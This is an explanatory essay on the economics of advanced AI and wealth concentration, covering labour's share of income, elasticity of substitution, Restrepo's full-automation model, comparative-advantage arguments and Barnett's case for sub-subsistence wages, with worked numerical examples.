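# Economic gravity wells: could advanced AI concentrate wealth and leave people working for AI systems?

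## The claim and the economics needed to judge it

The phrase "economic gravity well" describes the conjecture that advanced AI systems, or the people and firms that own them, could come to receive most income, while the work left to everyone else shrinks to tasks done for those systems. The image comes from physics, where a heavy body draws in matter and pulls harder as it gains mass. The phrase is not an established term in economics, but the worry is old. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the growth models economists have applied to AI, cites Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would soon be able to replace all human labour.

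The conjecture joins four claims:

1. Labour's share of income falls towards zero.
2. The income from capital goes to a small number of owners.
3. Most of the human work that remains is work for AI systems.
4. The process feeds itself, because owners spend the returns from AI on more AI capacity.

People often argue for one of these and conclude another. A falling labour share and narrow ownership usually appear together, as they do in the forecast in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). They expect most of the gains from AI-driven growth to go to a narrow group, such as the owners of AI labs and data centres, unless governments redistribute. They reason that everyone has one brain, so the ability to work is spread fairly evenly, whereas a person can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to heirs. They also allow that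 the AI itself might end up administering the gains, and note that inequality among a country's own residents would be the same whether the money went to foreigners or to an autonomous machine.

In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) makes a nearer-term version of the same argument. Data centres use a lot of capital but employ very few people, so shifting investment towards them lowers the demand for labour. Krugman expects wages to grow more slowly, and conceivably to fall in real terms, but probably without mass unemployment.

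Work for AI systems means human work that an AI system directs or immediately uses, regardless of who owns the system and pays the wage. Korinek's 2018 conference talk, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, is an early treatment of a related question. It examined what forces could make an economy serve artificial agents as well as humans. In Korinek's model, people and machines alike supply work and use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply. The machines don't need to be conscious. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a summary by the business school UVA Darden, applies the argument to technology companies, which absorb more and more of the economy's resources to maintain and improve themselves. This is close to the self-feeding claim. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* makes both ideas more concrete. It describes a first stage in which AI systems direct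 human labourers, before robots replace them, and expects the resulting industrial growth to increase the supply of energy and compute (the computing capacity to run AI systems).

### Pay and share

A wage is what one worker earns in an hour or a year, and the wage bill is the sum of everyone's wages. The labour share is the wage bill divided by national income, and the capital share is the remainder. Capital is everything productive besides labour. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives the examples of a barber's chair and scissors, or the equipment in a factory. Data centres, robots and software are also capital. Trammell and Patel write that the capital share in rich countries has historically moved between 20 and 40 percent.

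By definition, the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so the average wage and the labour share can move in opposite directions. Suppose output grows from 100 to 2,000 and the wage bill grows from 60 to 120, with the same number of workers. Average pay doubles, while the labour share falls from 60% to 6%.

Both descriptions are correct. The doubling of pay bears on whether workers can afford more food and medicine. But capital income has risen 47-fold, from 40 to 1,880, so owners would outbid workers almost every time for things that can't be manufactured, such as seaside land. The example also depends on how much output grew. When labor's share falls to a tenth of its old level, pay rises only if output per worker grows more than tenfold. With fivefold growth, the wage bill would have been 30, and pay would have halved.

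Predicting pay from the labour share therefore also requires a forecast of output. In the models Trammell and Korinek review, the labour share tends to zero in some scenarios where wages grow explosively, in others where wages settle at a low constant level, and in others where wages also tend to zero. In Restrepo's (2025) model, where computers can do all valuable work, the labour share converges to zero while wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to replace the worker, which is the value of that compute in its best alternative use.

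In standard economic theory, the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker or hour with everything else held fixed. In a competitive market, a firm that pays less than this loses its workers to rivals that pay more, and a worker who costs more than this loses the job. The same reasoning applies to machines. A marginal product depends on what other inputs are available. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with hammers. A third hammer adds little when people have only two hands, while hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. If doubling every input doubles output, paying each input its marginal product uses up exactly what the economy produces.

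Some owners earn economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. It usually persists because rivals cannot supply the same thing. The owner of the only well in a desert can charge far more for water than the well costs to maintain, and an AI company whose model nobody else can match could be in the same position. The capital share is all the income that does not go to labour, so it includes these rents as well as the ordinary return on machines.

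The distinction matters for pay. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, automation that lowered the labour share would raise average wages, because the gain in output would outweigh the fall in labour's share of it. They assume competition, and they say the result fails if rent extraction or market power drives the share down, in which case wages fall with no compensating rise in output. Under the conditions of their theorem, a single labour share, somewhere above zero, maximises wages for a given amount of capital per worker, and wages fall if the share drops below that level. They fitted the model to decades in which labour received most of the income, so it offers little guidance on a labour share of 6%.

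### How easily capital replaces labour

Whether more capital raises or lowers the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, explains σ by how firms respond to a change in relative costs. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, σ is about 2 if firms use 20% more equipment relative to labour, and close to zero if they barely change the mix.

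The usual way to build this into a model is the constant-elasticity production function, where output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

$$Y = A\left(\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

A stands for the general level of technology and α for the weight on capital. Take the marginal product of capital, multiply it by the amount of capital, and the result is capital income. Do the same for labour and divide one by the other. Most of the terms cancel:

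$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so more capital per worker raises the capital share. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the capital share falls as capital per worker rises. When σ is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and the shares stay constant. This is the Cobb-Douglas case. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the original Solow growth model used it.

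If the capital share starts at 40% and capital per worker rises tenfold, the new share depends on σ. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio of capital income to labour income falls from 0.67 to 0.067 and the capital share falls to about 6%. With σ = 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises to about 2.1 and the capital share to about 68%.

| σ | Capital share | Output | Wage bill | Capital income |
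|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 156 | 146 | 10 |
| 1 | 40% | 251 | 151 | 100 |
| 2 | 68% | 348 | 112 | 236 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 87% | 460 | 60 | 400 |

Wages rise both at σ = 0.5 and at σ = 2. Workers do better at 0.5, even though the economy does much worse, because their labour is scarce and all the new machines need it. Capital owners at 0.5 have ten times as much capital but a quarter of their old income. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert whose well-owners all keep digging until the desert is a swamp. They have far more water to sell, but it is worth less in total. Workers gain nothing only in the last row, where capital and labour are perfect substitutes.

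The same formula shows how much capital would have to grow to push the labour share towards zero. For the share to fall to 6% with σ = 2, capital per worker would have to grow about 550-fold. Output would then be 100 times its old level, and pay would be ten times its old level. If capital and labour were perfect substitutes, capital would have to grow only 23.5-fold, and pay would not change. The earlier example, in which pay doubled, corresponds to a σ of about 4.3 and about sixty times as much capital per worker.

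Albrecht makes the related point that a capital share of 100% has much stronger requirements than a rising capital share. Either capital must grow without bound, or labour and capital must become perfect substitutes, in which case he thinks labour becomes worthless however much capital exists. The second route looks wrong for the two-input model, because perfect substitution leaves the wage where it was and the labour share goes to zero only as the machines accumulate.

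More capital can lower wages, however, when production needs a third input that does not grow along with the machines. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates AI capital, which competes with labour over tasks, from ordinary physical capital. In its baseline, more AI lowers the labour share once σ exceeds 1 and lowers wages once σ exceeds about 3. Above that second threshold, AI substitutes for workers so closely that adding it is much like adding workers without adding buildings or equipment. Trammell and Korinek describe a harsher case, in which land is fixed in supply and hard to replace, and machines are perfect substitutes for people. Landowners then eventually receive nearly all income, and the wage falls to zero.

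Autor and Kausik cite studies that put σ between 0.5 and 1.5, and their own estimates are 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other eleven countries together. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. On these estimates, adding more capital of the existing kind would tend to raise the labour share.

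The conjecture's first claim amounts to saying that AI will change this. *by default capital will matter more than ever after agi*, a forum essay, says the key economic effect of AI is that capital becomes a more and more general substitute for labour. Past estimates cannot rule that out, and they might miss it because firms buy only the cheaper of two inputs that are perfect substitutes. As Trammell and Korinek observe, a robot that could fully replace a worker would have no effect on the economy until it cost less to rent than the worker's wage. After that, its effect could be large, even with no change in what the robot can do.

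### Which claims can hold without the others

*Narrow ownership, high labour share.* If ten families owned every machine in a country but wages still made up 60% of income, the families would be enormously rich and might well have too much political power. But most income would still reach people through their jobs. Trammell and Patel compare this to the American carrot industry, where two private firms grow 60 to 80% of the crop but hardly affect income inequality, because carrots bring in so little of national income.

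*Low labour share, broad ownership.* A public fund owns the data centres and robot factories and pays every resident the same dividend. Wages are 6% of income, and incomes are more equal than today. Autor and Kausik mention Norway, which invests its oil profits in a sovereign wealth fund, as a partial model.

*Work for AI systems, high labour share.* Software plans the work on every building site and hospital ward, but robots are still clumsy and expensive. Electricians and nurses take instructions from an AI system through a headset, and they earn more than ever because manual labour is scarce. Growiec and colleagues think a shortage of robots could favour manual workers for a time.

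Labour's share of income can be low even if nobody works for AI systems. In one such scenario, machines do everything they can, including maintaining other machines. The only jobs left are those that people want humans to do, such as the clergy and hospice nurses in Trammell and Korinek's example. These workers together earn 3% of national income, and all of them work for other people.

*Reinvestment without a falling labour share.* AI companies reinvest all their profits in compute, but one essential step in production still needs a person. Each round of investment makes compute cheaper and the human step more expensive. The labour share rises, as in the σ = 0.5 row, and the reinvestment loop weakens as returns fall.

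The labour share can keep falling even if owners spend all their profits on themselves, except for what it costs to replace worn-out machines. This happens if σ is above 1 and the replacements are so much better each time that the effective amount of capital keeps growing.

In this scenario, all four claims are true and the typical job pays well. A few hundred people own nearly all the compute and spend most of their returns on more of it. Wages have fallen to 6% of income. The typical job is repairing equipment on instructions from an AI system, and it pays twice what an average job pays now.

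## If computers can do all work: why labour's share could fall to zero

Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution describe machines that could do only some kinds of work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) instead assumes full automation, meaning that machines can do all economically valuable work, whether or not it is profitable to use them for all of it. In this model, labour's share of income falls to zero, but average pay ends up higher than before AI, and people may keep some jobs permanently.

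### Tasks, workers and compute

The economy has a long list of tasks. People can do a task, computers can do it, or the two can split it. For each task ω,

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

X(ω) is how much of task ω gets done, L(ω) is the human labour used and Q(ω) is the compute used. α(ω) is the amount of compute needed to do as much of the task as one worker. If α is 50, 100 units of compute contribute as much as two workers. If no amount of compute can do the task, α is infinite.

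Within a single task, then, compute and workers are perfect substitutes, but different tasks can still depend heavily on each other. A production function F combines all the tasks into output. Restrepo assumes only that F is smooth, that doing more of any task raises output (with diminishing returns), and that F has constant returns to scale, so doubling every task doubles output. Each worker has a skill that covers only some tasks.

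Restrepo adds two premises:

- Every task can be done with a finite amount of compute, so every α eventually becomes finite and settles at some level.
- The total amount of compute, Q, grows without bound.

Restrepo uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of work. An economy can have this knowledge and still be short of compute. The first premise does not imply that automation is cheap, because α can be finite and still enormous. For physical work, Restrepo treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy that controls machines. Restrepo also includes social tasks such as therapy, supposing that enough compute could make up for a therapist's human touch.

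The case for the second premise is mostly historical. The world's computing capacity rose from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second between 1980 and 2007. Restrepo cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup>.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to grow without limit. Restrepo's examples include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, logistics and national defence. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount during such growth, and its price stays bounded. Examples include arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and, Restrepo suspects, academic economics. People would be sorry to have less of this work, but they wouldn't treat a shortage as a crisis.

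The definition of a bottleneck is broader than the word suggests. In a constant-elasticity production function with σ = 2, if labour is fixed and capital grows forever, output grows without limit, so labour is hardly essential. But the value of an extra worker also grows without limit, which is enough to make labour a bottleneck. The same is true at every finite σ. Work is supplementary only if its price levels off however rich everyone else becomes, and it isn't obvious that hospitality or the courts would meet that condition. The lists are only illustrative, as Restrepo says, and the boundary depends on what people in the future want.

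### Why computers take over every bottleneck

Output in this economy can grow without limit as compute grows. Firms could always spread their compute evenly over all the tasks, and since every α is finite, doubling the compute would then at least double what computers produce. The allocation firms actually choose must produce at least as much as an even spread would.

If only people do some bottleneck task, its quantity cannot keep growing, because the number of people stays the same. By definition, the task's value must then rise without limit. The value of compute in its other uses does not, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Eventually one more unit of the task is worth more than the compute needed to produce it, so firms move compute to the task. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because leaving the task to people would fix the supply of something the economy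 needs while everything else kept growing.

People can keep working in bottleneck tasks alongside computers. The argument may never apply to supplementary work, because the value of the task levels off and can stay below the cost of automating it.

The next result is that output becomes a simple sum of compute and labour. Suppose for simplicity that all work is a bottleneck, so that firms use some compute in every task. Multiplying the task equation by α gives

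$$\alpha(\omega)X(\omega) = Q(\omega) + \alpha(\omega)L(\omega)$$

The right-hand side is the task's effective compute, meaning its actual compute plus the compute that its workers save. Firms can shift compute between tasks until it earns the same everywhere, so only the economy-wide total matters. With constant returns to scale, output is proportional to that total:

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_{\omega}\alpha(\omega)L(\omega)\right)$$

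A is the output from one more unit of compute. A worker adds Aα, and so contributes most in whichever task computers do least efficiently, the one with the highest α among the tasks the worker can do. Restrepo calls that highest α the compute-equivalent of the skill. Writing it as C(s) for skill s, and the number of people with that skill as H(s),

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_{s}C(s)H(s)\right), \qquad \text{wage}(s) = A\,C(s)$$

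The wage equals the opportunity cost of the compute that could replace the worker. It is positive because compute is scarce, and it stops growing because neither A nor C(s) depends on how much compute there is.

### A worked example

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and two tasks, running power stations and designing them. Every worker can do both. Output is the square root of the product of the amounts of the two tasks done. One unit of compute matches one worker at running a station, but it takes four units to match one worker at design.

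| Compute | Output | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 500 | 1 | 20% |
| 39,600 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |

With no compute, half the workers run stations and half design them. The first 100 units of compute gradually move everyone into design, and pay stays flat. Between 100 and 400 units, computers run all the stations and people do all the designing. Each new unit of compute makes design more valuable, and pay doubles over this range. At 400, a designer costs as much as the four units of compute that could do the same job. Beyond that point, firms put compute into design as well, and pay stops rising. Output is then a quarter of the compute plus 100, and the workers' total earnings stay at 100.

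This is where the paper's title comes from. If half the workers stopped working, output would fall by half in the first row but by only half a percent in the last.

### Why average pay ends up higher

Pay doubles in the example, and Restrepo proves more generally that total wages after AI are at least what they were before. In the proof, a small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without computers. Because of constant returns to scale, they would produce as much per head there as people did before AI. The rest of the economy would lose the output they now add, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they could produce more in the zone than they now earn, moving them would raise total output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved. So average wages must be at least as high as they were before AI.

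The result applies to workers as a group, so people with some skills can lose even as the total rises. The result also compares the new economy with one that has no compute, and it requires that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

People in supplementary jobs earn less than their compute-equivalent. Suppose the compute needed to replace a hotel receptionist would earn $40 an hour in other uses, and the receptionist earns $25. The hotel could automate the desk but has no reason to unless the receptionist's pay rises above $40. These jobs can therefore last indefinitely, but their pay can't rise above the value of the compute needed to replace the worker. Restrepo thinks much of today's work may turn out to be supplementary.

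Pay stops growing in the basic model partly because the only technology that improves is the method of turning compute into work. In an extension, some compute does scientific research, which makes all production more efficient. Ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances, and a parameter β measures how quickly. If compute grows at rate g, technology grows at g/β and output at g + g/β. Restrepo uses this to argue that AI in science raises growth, but that growth would explode only if compute did.

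In the extension, the wage is technology times A times C(s), so pay grows at the same rate as technology. With compute growing 20% a year and β = 2, output would grow 30% a year and pay 10%. Pay would double about every seven years, while labour's share would still go to zero. So even in Restrepo's framework, pay stagnates only if scientific progress is left out, but labour's share goes to zero either way.

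### How much compute it would take

Once computers can do every task, labour's share of income has a ceiling:

$$\text{labour share} \le \frac{\sum_s C(s)H(s)}{Q + \sum_s C(s)H(s)}$$

Restrepo uses estimates of the human brain's computing power for the workers' side of this formula. With 5 billion workers and 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second for each brain, the total is 5×10<sup>25</sup>. If the world's computers also perform 5×10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, the labour share can be at most 50%. If they perform a hundred times as many, it can be at most about 1%.

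*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, with perhaps 16 million of them running. Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates one H100 at about 2×10<sup>15</sup> eight-bit operations a second, so the chips sold could together perform about 4×10<sup>22</sup> operations a second. This is forty times Restrepo's figure for all the world's computers, which is based on a 2023 source, but it would still have to grow about 1,260-fold to match the workforce.

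At recent growth rates, that is closer than it sounds. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace held, compute would match the workforce in 2033 and reach a hundred times as much in about 2038. Restrepo's range for the brain runs from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and the answer moves with it:

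| Operations per second per brain | Growth needed from end of 2025 for a 50% ceiling | Years at 2.6-fold growth | Years to a ceiling of about 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 126-fold | 5 | 10 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 1,260-fold | 7½ | 12 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 12,600-fold | 10 | 15 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 126,000-fold | 12 | 17 |

If the world has 5×10<sup>27</sup> operations a second of compute, the ceiling on labour's share is 0.1% at the low estimate of the brain's computing power and 50% at the high one. The choice of estimate affects the dates less, because compute that grows 2.6-fold a year increases tenfold in about two and a half years.

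These are the dates by which there would be enough hardware if AI systems needed as much compute as a brain, and there is little reason to expect them to need exactly that much. The amount of compute a task takes depends on the algorithm. A pocket calculator does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of a brain's capacity, while some tasks that people find easy may need far more compute than a brain has. The comparison also treats people as working 24 hours a day. Someone on a 40-hour week works about a quarter of the time, and adjusting for this would cut the required growth by a factor of four. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts the chips' theoretical peak performance, and real performance can fall short of it, which would raise the required growth. Physical work also needs robots.

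The ceiling also applies only once computers can do every task. Until then, people who do work that no computer can do may earn far more than the formula allows. Even if computers could already do everything, the hardware of 2025 would set the ceiling at 99.9%, which would not limit labour's share because other kinds of capital already take a large part of income.

### Gradual and abrupt transitions

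Restrepo describes two extreme routes to this economy. On one, which the worked example follows, computers are able to do a task long before there is enough compute to make automating it worthwhile. Within each skill, firms automate the tasks that need the least compute first. When computers start on a task, workers leave it gradually, and their pay falls for a while in line with the price of compute. Once they have all moved on, their pay rises again until computers start on the next task. Total wages rise throughout.

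Heavy demand for compute in a few uses could slow this down further. *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo's slides for the paper, gives the example of science, which could at first absorb so much compute that little is left for automating the rest of the economy.

On the other route, compute is plentiful but know-how is missing, so firms automate a task as soon as somebody works out how. In the power station example, this would mean that compute has reached 10,000 but nobody has found a way to automate design. Output is 1,000, and because the 100 designers are the scarcest resource in the economy, each earns 5, ten times the pay before AI. Then someone finds a way to do one designer's work with four units of compute. Output jumps to 2,600, pay falls from 5 to 1, and the labour share drops from 50% to under 4%.

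Automating one of several tasks can raise or lower pay, depending on how much output rises. In this scenario, automating the last task that a skill covers always lowers pay, because the workers have no other tasks to move to and lose the premium they earned for being irreplaceable. Until then, they can do extremely well while people in other occupations are already losing income, so rising pay in an occupation is weak evidence that it is safe.

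### Would compute keep growing?

Restrepo treats the growth of compute as given. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that this leaves out much of what will determine the economy's path. Someone has to find it profitable to build the computers, and the technical gains that made computing cheap have slowed. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. They also cite a 2024 study of computer vision, which estimated that people would remain cheaper than computers for decades at many tasks computers could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

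AI hardware has grown much faster than those processor figures suggest, but mainly because companies keep spending more on it. Epoch AI reports that the large cloud companies raise their investment by about 70% a year, while AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective a year. It also reports that quarterly additions to capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It cannot keep growing by 70% a year for long unless the economy also grows much faster.

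If spending stayed at its 2025 level and chips kept improving by 30% a year, the 1,260-fold increase would take about 23 years instead of seven and a half, even if no chip ever wore out. This would delay the labour share's fall to zero but not prevent it. A permanent limit on compute would change the outcome. Thompson and colleagues consider such a limit possible if the cost of automating tasks falls too slowly to justify more investment. If compute stopped at four times the workforce's equivalent, for instance, the ceiling on the labour share would stay at 20%.

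Better algorithms could make up for a shortage of hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, compared with a 45-fold increase from more efficient hardware. In Restrepo's model, such progress lowers α, which brings full automation closer and can also lower pay. If design in the example needed one unit of compute per worker instead of four, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, but pay would fall from 1 to 0.5, its level before AI.

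### Scarce materials and changing tastes

Assuming constant returns to scale over compute and labour alone means assuming that no other input ever runs short. Thompson and colleagues doubt this, and give rare earth minerals as an example of an input that human work cannot readily produce. Their point seriously weakens Restrepo's result on pay, because workers in the computer-free zone would need land and materials, and would have to compete for them with a vastly richer economy. If a fixed stock of land earned half of all income, pay under full automation would halve each time effective compute quadrupled.

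Restrepo accepts that the proof breaks down in this case, but replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and land rents together would still rise. The second point is little help to workers who own no land. Unless the shortage of materials stops compute itself from growing, labour's share still falls, and landowners and mine owners share the gains with the owners of compute.

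Thompson and colleagues raise a similar doubt about consumption. F represents what people want as well as what firms can make, and people's wants don't fit constant returns to scale. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on health care, education and entertainment. They can get enough of some goods, and they want others mainly because their neighbours don't have them.

Once computers can do all of a worker's tasks at a finite cost, no firm will pay the worker more than the compute would cost, whatever people are buying. If there is a hundred times as much compute as it would take to replace the whole workforce, workers as a group can earn at most a hundredth of what the owners of compute earn. This limit on labour's share holds with or without constant returns. As people get richer, they may want far more health care, but if computers can provide it, the extra demand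 raises the price of compute along with the pay of nurses.

Thompson and colleagues point out that people might also want to work for its own sake. Full automation would then take away something they value, but their desire to work probably wouldn't raise labour's share, since people who enjoy a job tend to accept less money for it.

### Goods that need a human maker

Changing tastes would matter a great deal if they shifted towards work for which α is infinite, meaning that no amount of compute can do it. The premise that computers can do every task would then be false. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which spectators watch partly for the human struggle.

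They go on to show that Restrepo's conclusion holds even if computers can't do all work. It is enough that computers can do a set of tasks whose expansion lets output grow without limit, provided that the value of the remaining human work levels off. Athletes, for example, would then be doing supplementary work that nobody can automate, and the labour share would still go to zero.

Labour's share therefore depends on whether the value of human-made goods levels off. If it doesn't, the share depends on the elasticity of substitution between human-made and machine-made goods. If the elasticity is above 1, the price of human work rises without limit, but its share of spending still shrinks to zero. If it is below 1, human work takes a growing share of income, which reverses Restrepo's conclusion. This is the only objection that could overturn the result about labour's share without stopping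 the growth of compute.

Restrepo finds it hard to believe that anything valued for cultural reasons could be a bottleneck, because human performers compete with AI-generated entertainment and what a culture prizes is partly arbitrary. His example is that Tom Brady, the American football star, would have been poor in Colombia. He adds that even if everyone came to value some art form infinitely, only a select few performers would see their pay grow. That last argument concerns how many people would benefit rather than the size of labour's share. If a few thousand performers earned 30% of national income, the labour share would be 30%, even if that did little for anyone else.

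### Would today's workers gain?

Restrepo's guarantee on pay compares workers with those in an economy that has no compute. Today's workers already have computers, and many of them earn more because of it, so Thompson and colleagues think it is unclear whether workers would end up better off than they are now. They cite Autor and Thompson (2025), which found that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. They also worry that the owners of AI systems could become rich enough to dominate politics, in which case workers might not receive even the value of what they produce.

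The power-station economy shows how large the gap between the two baselines can be. Designers earned 5 just before the abrupt transition and end up earning 1, an 80% pay cut. That is still twice the 0.5 that workers earned before AI, which is the minimum Restrepo's theorem guarantees.

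## Whether comparative advantage protects human pay

In Restrepo's model, wages can't exceed the value of the compute needed to replace a worker. Some optimists about pay use the same idea to argue that people will have work as long as compute earns more in other uses, even if AI is better at everything. Their argument rests on comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817.

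In Ricardo's example, England needs 100 workers for a year to make a batch of cloth and 120 to make a batch of wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine, so it is better at both. To make a batch of cloth, Portugal gives up 1.125 batches of wine, while England gives up only 0.83. England therefore has the lower opportunity cost, and so the comparative advantage, in cloth. If the two countries swap cloth for wine one for one, England gets its wine for the work of 100 people instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the work of 80 instead of 90.

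### Smith's argument

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied comparative advantage to a world where AI outperforms people at every task. His example is a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because the venture capitalist's time is limited and better spent on deals. Smith argues that compute is the equivalent limit for AI, because there will always be a finite amount of it and human brains and muscles don't use any.

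Suppose some amount of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or do $2,000 of electrical engineering, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Using the compute for the appointment would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the human doctor keeps the work even though the human appointment is worth a fifth as much. Smith adds that pay could rise a lot. If output per person reached $10 million a year, rich customers would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor or $300 for a haircut.

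The doctor example holds the amount of compute fixed. As compute grows, firms put more of it into engineering, and the return on engineering falls. Once that return drops from $2,000 to $1,000, it becomes worth using AI for medicine too, and the human doctor can then charge only a fifth of what an AI appointment costs. Rich patients might be willing to pay $2,000, but those who care only about the treatment won't pay a human doctor that much when a better AI appointment costs less.

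### How high the ceiling is

Suppose an hour of compute earns $1,000 in research. AI needs one minute of compute to translate a document, and a person takes an hour. Using AI for the translation means giving up a minute of research, worth about $16.67. The person can therefore charge up to about $16.67 an hour before AI becomes the cheaper option.

If AI becomes ten times faster at translation, it needs six seconds, and the ceiling on the translator's price falls to about $1.67. The translator is as good as before and still has a comparative advantage in translation, and customers still gain by hiring the translator at any price below that ceiling.

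The translator's pay could recover if they changed jobs or if compute became more valuable. If the translator can also repair boilers, and a repair that takes a person an hour would use ten minutes of compute, the ceiling on their pay is about $167 an hour. People would move to whichever task saves the most compute per hour of their time, and their pay would hold up until AI got faster at that task too. If an hour of compute came to earn $10,000 in research, six seconds of it would be worth $16.67 again.

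When critics object that compute will become extremely cheap, Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI, so its opportunity cost keeps rising without limit. But pay depends on the value of one more hour of compute, which can stay flat while the total value of compute rises sharply. In Restrepo's model, the value of an extra hour keeps rising only if technology keeps improving.

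Price trends so far count against Smith's reply. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That figure reflects both the amount of compute a task takes and the price of compute, so it already includes any effect of rising demand. At that rate, the translator's ceiling would fall from $16.67 to $1.28 in one year and to 10 cents in two. The ceiling applies only to work that AI can do by itself, so this fast decline can coexist with high wages in most occupations.

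The translator might not earn the full $16.67. If there are enough human translators to meet all demand, they will undercut each other. If AI also does some of the translating, its cost sets the price. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's principle doesn't require both countries to specialise. When one country is much larger, it can make both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. An economy with abundant compute would be like the large country.

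### A gain from trade is not a living wage

Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can do better by trading than by not trading, but it doesn't determine how much better. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) argues that people could keep an advantage in a few remaining tasks while earning a fraction of their current wages.

Job counts can hide a fall in pay. In the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek explains that nearly everyone of working age who can work already does, so when demand for labour falls, most of the adjustment eventually comes through lower wages. After a period of job losses, employment could return to roughly its old level at much lower pay.

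Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that pay could fall too low to keep a person alive. His argument uses a production function with labour L, capital K and land W:

$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c}, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

Land stands for any essential input that investment cannot increase. Once AI can do any job, labour, L, includes AI workers as well as people. The wage is the marginal product of labour, aY/L, so it falls when L grows faster than output.

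In the short run, ordinary capital could be the scarce input. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be very hard. With a = 0.6, a hundredfold increase in workers alone would cut pay by 84%. Barnett concedes that this calculation is too simple, because AI workers would also build infrastructure and speed up research. He thinks technology could keep wages stable or rising for many years after AI can do every job.

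His long-run argument allows capital to grow as fast as the AI workforce. If both grow m-fold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by m<sup>−c</sup>. The effect depends heavily on how important land is:

| Land's exponent c | Pay after a 100-fold rise in labour and capital | Rise in A needed to keep pay constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | None |
| 0.1 | 37% lower | 1.6-fold |
| 0.3 | 75% lower | 4-fold |

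Modest technological progress could offset the fall in pay for a long time, but Barnett argues that it cannot do so forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation eventually slows, and each additional AI worker then lowers pay.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages had a floor. When pay fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AI workers remove that floor because they can keep multiplying as long as they earn their running costs, which could be lower than a person's cost of living.

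Barnett guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that "economic models suggest" these odds, but no model produced them. The argument from physical limits also gives little support to the earlier date. A wage collapse by 2045 would have to come from AI workers growing in number faster than ordinary capital grows, which is the part of the argument that Barnett calls potentially misleading.

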